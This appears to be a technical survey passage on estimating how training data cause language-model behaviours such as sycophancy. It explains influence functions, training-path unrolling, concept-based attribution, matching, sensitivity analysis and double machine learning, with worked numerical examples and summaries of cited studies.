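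Bae and colleagues explained why influence-function estimates differ from the results of leave-one-out retraining. The formula describes a model that continues training from its current parameters, whereas retraining starts from scratch and may reach different parameters. Damping acts as a penalty on moving far from the current parameters. If the original training stopped early, further training without the example also changes the model because it has trained for longer. These three differences explained most of the mismatch. Errors from the linear approximation and from solving the equations inexactly were at least ten times smaller in most of the networks.

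What the damped formula does track is a quantity that Bae and colleagues named the proximal Bregman response function. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) writes out its objective for a group of examples. For the removal of a single example z from a finished model with parameters θ₀, it becomes

(1/N)·Σ_v D(h_θ(x_v), h_θ₀(x_v)) − (1/N)·L(z, θ) + (λ/2)·‖θ − θ₀‖²

D is a Bregman divergence, which here measures how far the new model's output on each training example is from the finished model's. Minimizing the expression makes the model worse at z while changing its other outputs and its parameters as little as possible. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the damped Gauss-Newton formula as the exact influence for this objective. The counterfactual resembles making the finished model forget one example. It can help a developer find mislabeled pairs, but a fresh training run without the pair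 could produce a different model.

Influence functions also cannot separate stages of training, as Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*. Applying them to all of OLMo's pre-training, SFT and DPO data at once assumes that the final parameters are optimal for every stage, although later training may have made the model forget part of what it learned earlier.

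The size of H is also a problem, since it would have 49 billion billion entries for a model with 7 billion parameters. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied the damped Gauss-Newton approach to language models using an approximation called EK-FAC. EK-FAC treats layers as independent and breaks each layer's curvature into small matrices that are easy to invert.

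TRAK, also from 2023, compresses the gradients instead. It multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to get a much shorter vector, which it can store and reuse for any number of questions (*Concept-TRAK*, 2025). Such projections roughly preserve the angles between gradients, which the scores depend on. Storing 4,096 numbers for each of OLMo's 260,000 pairs would take about 4 gigabytes, compared with 7 million gigabytes for the full gradients. TRAK also averages over several trained models to reduce seed noise, so its scores describe the training recipe more than any particular model.

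### Following the path of training

Unrolling estimates an example's effect by following the training run step by step, without assuming that training reaches an optimum. Suppose a training step with learning rate η leaves out one example z from a batch of B. The parameters then differ from the original run's by (η/B)·∇L(z, θ). In plain gradient descent, each later step multiplies this difference by I − ηH_t, where I is the identity matrix and H_t is the curvature at step t. Multiplying the difference at the last step by the gradient of the metric gives the example's effect in that run.

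If ηH is 0.1 in some direction, only 0.5% of the difference remains after 50 steps, while in a flat direction all of it remains. Unrolling thus distinguishes early examples from late ones, and it works for a model that never converged. However, the standard calculation needs every intermediate state of the parameters, which is far too much to store for a large model.

Bae, Lin and colleagues reduced this requirement with a method named SOURCE. They split training into segments and treat the gradients and curvature within each as statistically stable. The algebra for one direction shows why this helps. If an example contributes a push of η at each of K steps and the curvature is h, the total left at the end is

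η·Σ_k (1 − ηh)^k = (1 − (1 − ηh)^K)/h, with k running from 0 to K − 1

In a curved direction, this approaches 1/h as training gets longer. That is the one-dimensional version of H⁻¹, so the result is an ordinary influence function. In a flat direction, it approaches ηK, which is finite, whereas 1/h would grow without limit. Bae, Lin and colleagues used only six checkpoints in their experiments. They found that SOURCE predicted the results of retraining better than earlier methods in regression, image classification, text classification and language modeling, with the clearest advantage for unconverged models and training in several stages. SFT and DPO could be separate segments for OLMo.

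*MAGIC* computes the exact derivative of the metric with respect to the data weights. It treats the training run as a function from those weights to the metric and applies the chain rule backward from the last step. At each step it reloads the model's state and the batch, records how the weights of the examples in that batch affected the metric, and carries the remaining sensitivity back to the previous step. To save memory, it keeps only a few states and recomputes the others as needed.

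The tests kept the seed fixed, removed random 1% subsets of the training data and compared predicted with actual losses. The correlation was 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than chance. It was 0.96 for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, against 0.25 for the best earlier method.

Each metric needs its own backward pass, which takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. Explaining thousands of answers separately would therefore take a lot of compute, but a developer who averages 11,000 answers into one sycophancy metric needs only one pass. That would take far less compute than the 6,400 runs that random retraining could need to estimate a single pair's effect. MAGIC requires a smooth training procedure, in which small changes in data weights have well-behaved effects, and many standard recipes are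 not smooth. The developer might therefore have to rerun OLMo's DPO stage with a modified recipe and explain that model instead. MAGIC's accuracy also fell as the share of data removed rose toward 20%. A suspected slice of 60,000 pairs is 23% of the data, and because its pairs share a property, they may all push the model the same way, unlike a random subset.

*Bergson* (2026), which presents an open-source library for data attribution, applies MAGIC to a model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 130 million tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from a collection of hazardous biology texts, and scored each token's contribution to the model's performance on biosecurity questions. Retraining without the top-scoring 10% of tokens raised the loss on those questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when a random 10% was removed. The top-scoring tokens clearly mattered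 more than random ones, but this comparison does not test whether MAGIC predicted the size of the effect correctly.

### Errors along the path

Most methods that follow the training path assume plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with AdamW. AdamW uses earlier gradients to compute each step and scales the step separately for each parameter, so leaving out one example also changes how the model responds to later ones. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They left an example out of a single training step, reran the rest of training, and compared the true changes in loss with the estimates. The table gives the rank correlation between the two, where 1 means the rankings match exactly.

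| Model and data | Learning rate | Estimate assuming plain gradient descent | Estimate accounting for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Image classifier, handwritten digits | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
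| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Accounting for the right optimizer improved the estimates in every case, but they could still rank examples poorly. Most of the remaining error came from the straight-line approximation to the change in parameters. A higher learning rate increases the error at each step, and the errors accumulate over longer stretches of training. On the small classifiers, the estimates near the end of training ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates tested.

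Deng and colleagues also derived a way to estimate the error for each example without retraining. On the small image classifiers, the estimates had a correlation of between 0.83 and 0.89 with the true error. A developer could use them to find less reliable scores. The same trade-off appeared when they used attribution to choose training data during a run. Predicting each example's effect 5 steps ahead worked best at a learning rate of 0.01, while the best horizon at 0.0001 was 25 steps.

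These correlations are not comparable with MAGIC's 0.97 because MAGIC predicted the combined effect of removing 1% of the data, whereas Deng and colleagues ranked the effects of leaving one example out of one training step. Their tests covered models of up to about a billion parameters and did not include preference training. In DPO, each pair's effect depends on two responses, so evidence from SFT may not apply.

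### From single answers to whole behaviors

Sycophancy can take many forms of words, while the standard influence formula uses the loss on a particular answer. High scores may then go to training examples that merely share its vocabulary. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replaced that loss with the strength of a concept inside the model. A direction v in the model's internal activations represents the concept, for instance "evil" or "sycophantic", and the metric is

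m(θ) = vᵀ·a(x, θ)

where a(x, θ) is the vector of activations at one layer when the model reads x. The rest of the influence formula stays the same.

In one example, a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge with violent advice that also mentioned identity checks and privacy. Ordinary influence functions traced the answer to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while Concept Influence traced it to examples about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

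The main tests concerned emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave in unrelated conversations. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B on four datasets, each half benign and half harmful. They ranked the examples, removed those at the top or bottom of the ranking, trained again and had another language model score the result. Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on every dataset, for both "evil" and sycophancy. Training Qwen on all the insecure-code data gave it an evil score of about 1 out of 100, and training on only the most influential examples raised that score roughly tenfold.

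Retraining makes these results stronger evidence than a list of plausible-looking examples would be. But half of each dataset was deliberately harmful, so the signal was strong. The signals in OLMo's preference data may be much weaker.

The researchers also tested real post-training data, using the English part of the OpenAssistant conversations. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all of it raised the instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and the evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. They then trained on only the examples that each method ranked as safest. When they kept very little data, Concept Influence did slightly worse than ordinary influence functions, though the difference was within the margin of error. It did better when they kept more than 10%. A probe-based filter that needs much less compute did best overall. The evil score rose with the amount of data, so part of any reduction from filtering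 may come from shorter training. Comparing methods at the same share of data avoids this problem.

Concept Influence is no faster than the method it modifies. Each took about 20 minutes to score 1,000 examples, not counting the Hessian inversion. At that speed, 260,000 examples would take three and a half days.

### Deleting documents and suppressing tokens

Deleting the training documents with the highest influence scores does not always reduce a behavior much. *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) trained Pythia-160M, a small language model, on a billion tokens of web text. It averaged the gradients of many toxic completions to define the behavior, scored every training document with EK-FAC, deleted the top-ranked documents and retrained from scratch. Deleting up to 10% of the data cut toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half cut it by 33%, but also worsened perplexity (a measure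 of prediction error) by 21% and accuracy on a word-prediction test by 13%.

The researchers attributed this failure partly to scoring whole documents. A long document may contain only one toxic sentence, and common words unrelated to toxicity can raise the document's score. They therefore scored individual tokens and subtracted each token's influence on harmless completions. From documents with many high-scoring tokens, they selected those tokens and their immediate neighbors, totaling 2% of the data. They then trained the model with a penalty for giving the selected tokens a high probability.

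For Pythia-160M, the average toxicity of the worst of 25 completions fell from 0.56 to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing documents flagged by a toxicity classifier reduced it only to 0.34. Token scores from Pythia-160M also worked for models of up to a billion parameters, although all the models trained on the same text.

However, the penalty is a different treatment from deletion. It trains the model to avoid certain words, so its effect does not measure how much toxicity those words had caused. Another test by Coalson and colleagues, on Pythia-410M, separates the effect of omitting tokens from the effect of penalizing them. The toxicity score was 0.57 without any intervention, 0.36 after filtering with the classifier, 0.30 when the selected tokens were left out of the loss, and 0.14 when they were penalized. Leaving the tokens out therefore lowered the score by 0.27, and penalizing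 them lowered it by a further 0.16. Only the first reduction resembles the effect of removing data, and the match is imperfect because the model still received the tokens as context for the words that followed.

Matlin and colleagues suggest that the deletion failed because it targeted documents, while the toxicity came from smaller passages within them. They also note that the study does not establish whether the same selection rule would work on new text, or whether it would outperform a low-compute token classifier once the compute needed to calculate influence is included.

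### Why scores do not add up

Most gradient methods score a slice by adding up the scores of its members, which is misleading when the members support the same habit. A simple model shows how large the error can be. A parameter θ measures the habit's strength. A fraction a of the training examples pulls θ toward 1, each with the loss ½(θ − 1)². The other examples do not affect θ, and a penalty of (λ/2)·θ² pulls it toward 0. The optimum is θ* = a/(a + λ), so the habit has a strength of 0.9 when λ = a/9.

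Removing all the examples that support the habit would reduce it to 0, a change of −0.9. For each example the gradient is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, and H is a + λ = 10a/9. Adding up the predictions for all aN examples gives

aN × (1/N) × 9/(10a) × (−0.1) = −0.09

The predictions for the individual examples add up to only a tenth of the true effect of removing the slice. Each prediction is calculated as if the other examples stayed in the training data and continued to support the habit. Removing the whole slice removes that support too, and changes H.

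Recomputing the curvature without the slice solves this problem when the loss is quadratic. H is then a/9, and the prediction becomes −0.1a ÷ (a/9) = −0.9, which is correct. Testing 20 slices this way takes 20 new curvature estimates, which may be feasible. In a neural network, the gradients also change as the model moves away from its current parameters, so even a correct H may not give the right prediction. A developer who suspects that a large slice caused a behavior still needs at least one pair of training runs, one with the slice and one without.

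### When the model shapes its own data

The discussion so far has assumed that removing an example leaves the rest of the training data unchanged. This is true for DPO on OLMo's fixed set of pairs, but not for online training, where the model writes new responses, receives feedback on them and is trained on both. In online training, an early example changes both the model and the data it later collects.

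*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* distinguishes two effects of a training example that a developer might want to estimate. Both are the change that results from removing the learning from that example. In replay, the later data stay as the original run recorded them, while in intervention, the altered model collects its own later data. The two effects can have opposite signs, as the paper shows for a simple learner that chooses between two options with uncertain rewards.

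Something similar could happen with sycophancy. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an early example makes a model more flattering, graders then see many flattering answers and mark them down, and the final sycophancy rate is 20%. If the developer removes the example but replays the original grades, the rate might fall to 18%. If the model trained without the example writes its own answers for grading, graders would see less flattery and discourage it less often, and the rate might end at 25%. The example's estimated effect is therefore an increase of 2 percentage points under replay and a decrease of 5 under intervention.

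*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* proves that replay results do not in general determine the effect of an intervention, even when they are available for every possible sequence of later data and the probability of each sequence in the original run is known. Determining the effect also requires knowing how the altered model would change those probabilities.

This is possible when the model affects later data only through the actions it chooses, the probabilities of those actions are known, and the original model had some chance of taking every action the altered one might take. The last condition is a form of positivity, which the fixed-dataset formula did not need. The developer can then reweight the recorded data by the ratio of the two models' probabilities. A language model's probabilities for its own responses are available, but the probability of a long response is the product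 of hundreds of token probabilities, so a few recorded responses could end up with nearly all the weight. The method fails if the model also changes which prompts arrive or how people grade the answers in ways nobody has recorded. For example, users who receive flattering replies might start asking for more reassurance.

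## Matching and adjustment for observed differences

Random retraining and gradient methods require access to the training process. Matching and adjustment need only records of treated and untreated units and of any other factors that might explain the difference between them. The units can be a company's past training runs, models that other organizations have published, or individual facts and prompts.

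### Matched pairs and propensity scores

Exact matching pairs each treated unit with an untreated unit that has the same value of every recorded confounder, then averages the differences in outcome within the pairs. A developer would pair a large model that was trained on the validating slice with a large model that was not. Because every treated unit is paired but some untreated units are not, the result is the average effect on the treated units.

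Exact matches become harder to find as the number of confounders grows. Ten yes-or-no confounders have 1,024 possible combinations, and a hundred models can cover at most a hundred of them. Learning rates may never match exactly, so the developer has to pair models with the nearest values, which leaves a small difference within each pair.

The propensity score reduces all the confounders to one number, the probability that a unit with confounders L receives the treatment:

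e(L) = P(A = 1 | L)

Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin proved in 1983 that if matching on all of L removes the confounding, matching on e(L) does too. Suppose a developer gave the slice to 30% of its 100 large English models and 30% of its 200 small bilingual ones, so e(L) is 0.3 for every model. The treated group contains 30 large and 60 small models, and the untreated group contains 70 large and 140 small. Both groups are one-third large, so size and language cannot explain a difference between them, even if the developer pairs some large models with small ones.

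These probabilities are usually unknown, so the developer estimates them from the records, often with logistic regression. Machine-learning models, as used in double machine learning, can make the adjustment more flexible. A probability of 0 or 1 means that positivity fails and the unit has no possible match. After matching, the developer should check that the two groups have similar model sizes, learning rates and SFT data, though this check covers only recorded variables.

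### The backdoor formula

A causal graph helps in choosing which variables to match on. It has an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. A backdoor path, as *Causal Prompting for Implicit Sentiment Analysis with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it, leads from the treatment to the outcome but starts with an arrow pointing into the treatment. For the hundred fine-tuned models, one such path is slice ← model size → sycophancy. A set of variables Z satisfies the backdoor criterion if it blocks every backdoor path and includes no consequences of the treatment. In that case

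P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ_z P(Y | X = x, Z = z)·P(Z = z)

Here do(X = x) means that someone sets X to x, whereas P(Y | X = x) describes the units that happened to have that value. The right-hand side is the standardization formula again, and the reasons for choosing Z come from the graph.

*Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (2026) compares the two kinds of probability by experiment. The researchers generate collections of text from many small artificial languages and train a model on each collection. In one condition they sample only collections that happen to have a certain property, and in the other they impose the property. The first condition favors languages that often produce the property, and those languages may be easier or harder to learn for other reasons.

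Adjusting for more variables can make an estimate worse. If the slice makes a model friendlier and friendliness makes it give in to users, adjusting for friendliness removes part of the effect the developer wants to measure. Adjusting for a variable that both the treatment and the outcome affect can create an association where there is no effect. Suppose a company publishes a model only if it was trained on the slice or rarely gives in to users. Studying only published models then amounts to adjusting for publication. The published models without the slice will all have low sycophancy rates, so the slice will appear to raise sycophancy even if it does nothing.

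The formula works only under ignorability, the assumption that Z contains every confounder that matters, so that among units with the same Z the treatment is independent of Y(0) and Y(1). Records cannot confirm this assumption because they contain only one potential outcome for each unit. If Z omits a confounder that matters, collecting more records makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias.

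### Sensitivity analysis

A sensitivity analysis calculates how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. In the simplest version,

estimated effect = true effect + γ·δ

where γ is the hidden variable's effect on the outcome, and δ is how much more common the variable is among treated units than among untreated units with the same recorded confounders. Suppose a matched comparison gives an effect of 5 points, but the developer suspects that teams using the slice also tended to use a flattering SFT dataset. If that dataset adds 10 points to the sycophancy rate, it would have to be 50 percentage points more common among models with the slice to explain the whole estimate. If it is 20 percentage points more common, the true effect is 3 points.

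Jerome Cornfield and colleagues used this kind of argument in 1959 to defend the link between smoking and lung cancer. Smokers had about nine times the risk of nonsmokers, so a hidden trait that explained the whole link would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers, and nobody could name such a trait.

A developer who can bound γ·δ between −3 and 3 points can report that the effect is between 2 and 8 points. This is a form of partial identification, which gives a range when the data cannot determine a single value. Frauen and colleagues recommend both techniques for language-model development. However, the bounds must come from outside the data, and a training recipe may contain dozens of unrecorded choices that could affect sycophancy.

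### Word counts and factual answers

In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) applied matching and the backdoor formula to training data. They studied masked language models, an older type that fills in a blank in a sentence. When such a model completes "Barack Obama was born in ___", its answer may come from a fact it has learned or just from how often a place appears near Obama's name. Testing this by retraining would have required a new model for every change in the word counts, so they tried to estimate the effect of these counts from existing models.

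Their causal graph starts with facts about the world, which determine how often a subject such as Obama and an object such as Chicago appear together. The facts, these counts and patterns (sentence templates such as "X was born in Y") produce the sentences in the dataset. The dataset trains the model, and the model and the prompt produce the prediction. The researchers drew the graph themselves over several rounds of discussion, and every missing arrow is an assumption that one variable has no direct effect on another.

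A unit was a combination of subject, object, relation and pattern. The team tested three hypotheses about what drives predictions.

| Hypothesis | Treated unit | Matched control | Formula adjusts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The full sentence appears in the training data | The same fact in a wording that does not appear | Pattern, whether the fact is true, subject–object count |
| Pattern–object | The object appears most often with the pattern | The same subject and pattern with the next most frequent object | Whether the full sentence appears |
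| Subject–object | The object appears most often with the subject | The same subject and pattern with the next most frequent object | Subject–object count, in five ranges |

The controls had to be plausible answers, so a birthplace was compared only with other places. For the subject–object hypothesis, the researchers also wrote 194 "anti-patterns", which keep the type of answer but change the relation. One anti-pattern for "X worked for Y" is "X acquired Y". A model that ignores the relation and relies on the counts will give the same answer to both.

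The researchers tested 32 models: two sizes of BERT, 25 copies of the smaller BERT with different seeds, four sizes of a related model called ALBERT, and one RoBERTa model. They trained the RoBERTa model themselves on BERT's data because RoBERTa's original training data are not public. The estimated effects are in percentage points.

| Model | Exact match | Pattern–object | Subject–object |
|---|---|---|---|
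| BERT-base | 2.95 | 12.42 | 18.54 |
| BERT-large | 4.14 | 9.27 | 19.81 |
| 25 copies of BERT-base, average | 3.73 | 9.12 | 17.83 |
| ALBERT, range over four sizes | 4.24 to 6.32 | 3.10 to 8.15 | 13.95 to 16.52 |
| RoBERTa-base | 5.39 | 16.62 | 5.83 |

After adjustment, BERT-base chose the object that co-occurred most often with the subject 18.54 points more often than the runner-up. Elazar and colleagues interpret this difference as the share of predictions that depend on the count. In the two co-occurrence tests, however, a treated unit and its control have the same prompt and therefore the same prediction. These tests compare two possible answers from one trained model, so the claim about what a different dataset would have produced depends on the causal graph.

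A hypothetical model that always gave the correct answer would score only 0.23 on the subject–object test, so the frequency of correct answers does not explain the effect. Untrained control models with random weights scored close to zero on that test. On the pattern–object test they scored from −3.52 to 3.58, so ALBERT-base's 3.10 there is weak evidence of an effect. The effect also varied widely between relations, which the averages do not show. Across the 25 copies of BERT-base, the mean subject–object effect was 57.73 points for manufacturers and 0.01 for occupations.

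Elazar and colleagues call unobserved confounding "the Achilles heel" of most non-experimental studies, including theirs. They acknowledge that ignorability is untestable and leave sensitivity analysis to future work. Their counts missed text that connects a subject and an object without naming both in the same sentence, and this text could be a hidden confounder. It is probably more common for pairs with high counts, and the model could learn the same association from it.

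### Later tests by retraining

Three years later, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) tested the role of co-occurrence by experiment in *Rewriting History*, using OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. For each fact, they found the checkpoint at which a model first answered correctly and continued to do so. They then returned to the previous checkpoint and, in the next stretch of training data, replaced the documents that mentioned both the fact's subject and its object. They retrained the model on that stretch, with five runs per condition.

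The replacements affected 0.5% to 4.7% of the documents. Accuracy on the chosen facts fell but remained 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above that of always guessing the most common object. Replacing every document that mentioned either the subject or the object stopped the model from learning the facts at all, but this changed 17% to 44% of the documents and so altered much else in the training data. Moving documents with co-occurrences earlier in training made the model learn facts sooner.

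These results confirm that co-occurrence affects factual answers but is far from the only influence on them. They do not test the 18.54-point figure, because the later study used a different type of model, changed only one stretch of training and measured accuracy on recently learned facts. Nadkarni and colleagues also found that repeating the same stretch with identical data and starting weights gave different results, which they attribute to spreading the computation over many processors.

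They applied the method to gender bias, a broader behavior, by swapping the gender of pronouns in documents that mentioned stereotyped professions. This reduced the bias at both model sizes. They measured bias by comparing how accurately a model identified which of two people a pronoun referred to when the pronoun fit the stereotype and when it went against it.

The effect of a change in frequency can also depend on its direction. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) reports an experiment on verbs that can take two forms, such as "give a book to Mary" and "give Mary a book". The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on altered data for 10 verbs, using five seeds and 10 control verbs. Tripling the frequency of the first form changed the model's preference by 0.73 on their scale, but tripling the second changed it by only 0.29 in the opposite direction. A regression with one slope for frequency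 would not capture this asymmetry.

### Comparing models that already exist

Researchers can also compare the hundreds of models that companies and laboratories have published, treating each model as one unit, without training any themselves. But the builders chose each model's data together with its size, architecture and training method, and different models were often built years apart.

In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) collected 92 pretrained models with 11 million to 110 billion parameters. They recorded each model's size, architecture and amount of training data, and the shares of web text, code, books, reference works and academic writing in that data. Many companies publish few details about their data, so the researchers also generated text from each model and classified it by type. They then used regressions based on decision trees to predict scores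 on 12 benchmarks. Including architecture and data composition reduced the prediction error by 3% to 28% compared with using only model size and amount of training data.

Models with more code in their training data did better at programming, but those with more than about 20–25% code did worse on several language tests. Models that generated more web-like text scored lower on a test of truthfulness. The regressions adjust for model size and amount of training data, but not for every choice a laboratory makes along with its data mixture. Liu and colleagues measured each feature's importance with Shapley values, which here divide the regression's prediction among the features and do not measure the effect of training on a kind of data.

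The researchers checked the findings by training 460-million-parameter models on different mixtures, each for 10 billion tokens. The results mostly agreed with the regressions. One exception was a loss-based measure of truthfulness, which was slightly better with 50% web data than with 30%, although accuracy followed the expected trend. A separate check for publication bias covered architecture choices and could not include unreleased models. The researchers state that causal claims would require experiments.

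Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024), in *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, do not need to know what the models trained on. They measured how well 90 public models predict text from 9,841 web domains, then calculated a coefficient for each domain j:

γ_j = Σ_{k≠l} sign(y_k − y_l)·(rank_j(k) − rank_j(l))

Here y is a model's error on a benchmark, and rank_j orders the models by their loss on text from domain j. The coefficient is high if models that predict the domain's text well also tend to do well on the benchmark. A developer then trains on the domains with the highest coefficients.

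The formula does not explicitly adjust for model size. Larger models usually predict most text better and score better on benchmarks, which raises the coefficients of most domains together. The method uses only the order of the domains, which reduces the harm from this.

Thrush and colleagues trained 160-million-parameter models on the selected data. Across eight benchmarks, their method ranked 1.75 on average among seven methods, compared with 3.75 for no selection and 1.375 for the best hand-built filter. In preregistered runs with up to 1.4 billion parameters, the gains grew with model size but disappeared when the data had already been heavily filtered. These experiments show that the coefficients are useful for choosing data, but not that a coefficient estimates the effect of training on its domain. The researchers note that nobody can learn how the mixture affects a model's predictions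 from models whose mixtures are unknown.

A confounder can sometimes be controlled without being measured. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They estimated the advantage of models from after November 2023 with the regression

A = α·max(0, log C − c) + θ·N + r + error

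where A is accuracy, C is the computing used in pretraining, c is the point at which accuracy starts to rise, r is the accuracy of random guessing, and N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. For the same amount of computing, newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. The researchers calculated standard errors by model family, because models in a family share a recipe and do not count as independent units.

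They suspected that newer models had trained on more data resembling the tests. Since most companies do not publish their data, they could not adjust for this directly. Instead, they fine-tuned every model on the same task data, about 100,000 examples for MMLU and 600,000 for GSM8K. On both tests, the gap between newer and older models fell to about half a point and was no longer statistically significant.

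Fine-tuning the older models on task data reproduced the gaps, giving them advantages of 8.6 and 22.3 points over the originals. Further fine-tuning of both groups removed these advantages. Before adjustment, models trained on both English and Chinese scored 9 points higher on MMLU and 12 points higher on GSM8K than models trained mainly on English. That difference also vanished after the same fine-tuning, so an analyst who credited Chinese text with better mathematics would probably have been wrong.

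The adjustment assumes that extra task data stop helping once a model has had enough, so that all the models end at the same level. It could also hide a gap with a different cause if fine-tuning corrects that cause too. The researchers were able to create a similar gap with task data, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out. For sycophancy, a similar test would require training many models on validating pairs until their rates stop rising.

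### Matching prompts near and far from a slice

A developer who has only one trained model might compare its answers to different questions. *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024) groups test questions by how many phrases they share with the training data of the Pythia models. In models with more than 410 million parameters, performance generally rises with the number of shared phrases. However, the questions in one range of overlap included more reasoning and mathematics problems, which were harder for the models. Question difficulty is therefore a confounder, and matching questions by difficulty would reduce the confounding.

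The corresponding design for OLMo would compare test prompts that resemble the validating slice with prompts that do not. If the slice contains many conversations about relationships and health, prompts on these topics count as near and prompts about chemistry as far. The developer matches each near prompt with a far one of similar length and difficulty on which the model gave in equally often before preference training. The difference in sycophancy between the matched prompts is supposed to be the effect of the slice.

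Suppose the model gives in on 34% of near prompts and 32% of far ones, and that both rates were 12% before preference training. The estimated effect is 2 percentage points, but two very different histories could have produced these rates.

| | Near prompts | Far prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rate, with the slice | 34% | 32% |
| Rate without the slice, if the slice caused the whole rise | 12% | 12% |
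| Rate without the slice, if other pairs caused the general rise | 32% | 32% |

In the first history, the slice raised sycophancy by 20 points on all prompts and by another 2 on prompts near it. In the second, it raised sycophancy only on the nearby prompts, by 2 points. If a tenth of the test prompts are near the slice, its effect on the overall rate is 20.2 points in the first history and 0.2 in the second, but the design gives an estimate of 2 points for both.

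The reason is interference. Far prompts are supposed to represent a model without the slice, but the model that answers them trained on it. Writing out what the comparison measures makes the problem clear:

near rate − far rate = (effect on near prompts) − (effect on far prompts) + (difference without the slice)

In the first history this is 22 − 20 + 0 = 2. Matching shrinks the last term, which is already zero here, so better matching would not change the result. Any effect that all the prompts share cancels out, however large. If the slice had raised sycophancy by 20 points on far prompts and 15 on near ones, the estimate would be a 5-point reduction.

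Comparisons within one model are more reliable when the effect is local. When Nadkarni and colleagues removed documents about certain facts, accuracy on other facts barely changed, so the other facts were reasonable controls. Effects on sycophancy may spread much further, since preference training raised OLMo's rate even though the data contained no examples of a model giving in. Vaccine researchers handle spillover by assigning whole villages to treatment or control, which works if infection rarely crosses between villages. The equivalent for a language model is to assign whole training runs, as random retraining does.

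## Double machine learning

Matching works well when training runs differ in one or two recorded ways, but a company's records may contain hundreds of variables, from learning rates to written notes on why a team chose its data. Double machine learning (DML) adjusts for these variables with prediction algorithms such as random forests and neural networks, so the analyst does not have to specify how each one affects the outcome. *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters* (Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues, 2016) showed how to keep the algorithms' errors from spoiling the estimate. The method still assumes that the records include every important confounder. *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2025) stresses that DML is useful only after the analyst has defined the estimand and understood the assumptions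 that connect it to the data.

### Two predictions and one regression

The standard version uses a partially linear model:

Y = τ·A + g(L) + U

A = e(L) + V

For each training run, Y is the sycophancy rate, A is 1 if the training data included the slice and 0 otherwise, and L contains everything the developer recorded about the run. The effect of the slice is τ. The function g(L) gives the expected rate without the slice and can take any form, while e(L) is the propensity score. U and V are the parts of the outcome and the treatment that L cannot predict, and both average zero at every value of L.

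Averaging the first equation over runs with the same L gives the expected outcome, q(L) = τ·e(L) + g(L). Subtracting this from the first equation removes g:

Y − q(L) = τ·(A − e(L)) + U

The developer therefore trains one algorithm to predict which runs received the slice and another to predict the sycophancy rate, in both cases from L alone. The differences between the actual and predicted values are called residuals. A regression of the outcome residuals on the treatment residuals then estimates the effect:

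estimate = Σ(A − e)(Y − q) / Σ(A − e)²

For the hundred fine-tuned models, L is model size. The company gave the slice to 80% of the large models and 20% of the small ones, so the predicted treatment is 0.8 or 0.2. The average sycophancy rate is 34% for large models and 11% for small ones.

| Models | Number | Treatment residual | Outcome residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, with the slice | 40 | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 | 35 − 34 = 1 |
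| Large, without the slice | 10 | 0 − 0.8 = −0.8 | 30 − 34 = −4 |
| Small, with the slice | 10 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 15 − 11 = 4 |
| Small, without the slice | 40 | 0 − 0.2 = −0.2 | 10 − 11 = −1 |

The products of the two residuals add up to 80 and the squared treatment residuals add up to 16, so the estimate is 80/16 = 5 points. This is the true effect, whereas the raw comparison gave 17.

With one yes-or-no confounder, standardization gives the same answer as DML with less work. DML becomes useful when L is long or contains text. Ahrens and colleagues discuss a study that estimated how the pay offered for a task in an online job market affects the time it takes to fill. The controls included the written task descriptions, and nobody could sensibly specify a formula for their effect in advance. A developer could use the notes on each training run as controls in the same way.

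If the slice's effect varies between runs, the residual regression gives the most weight to the kinds of run whose treatment was hardest to predict. The weight is e(1 − e), which is 0.16 for both sizes in the example. Suppose instead that 90% of the large models and 50% of the small ones were trained on the slice, with effects of 8 and 2 points. The average effect over equal numbers of each is 5 points, but the regression would return 3.6.

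### Why the errors multiply

Prediction algorithms usually pull their predictions toward the average to avoid fitting noise. This practice, called regularization, improves predictions for new cases but leaves systematic errors. In the example, an algorithm might predict treatments of 0.7 and 0.3 instead of 0.8 and 0.2, and outcomes of 32 and 13 instead of 34 and 11. Write d_e for the error in the predicted treatment and d_q for the error in the predicted outcome. Since U and V average zero at every L, the terms that contain only one error cancel, and the regression returns

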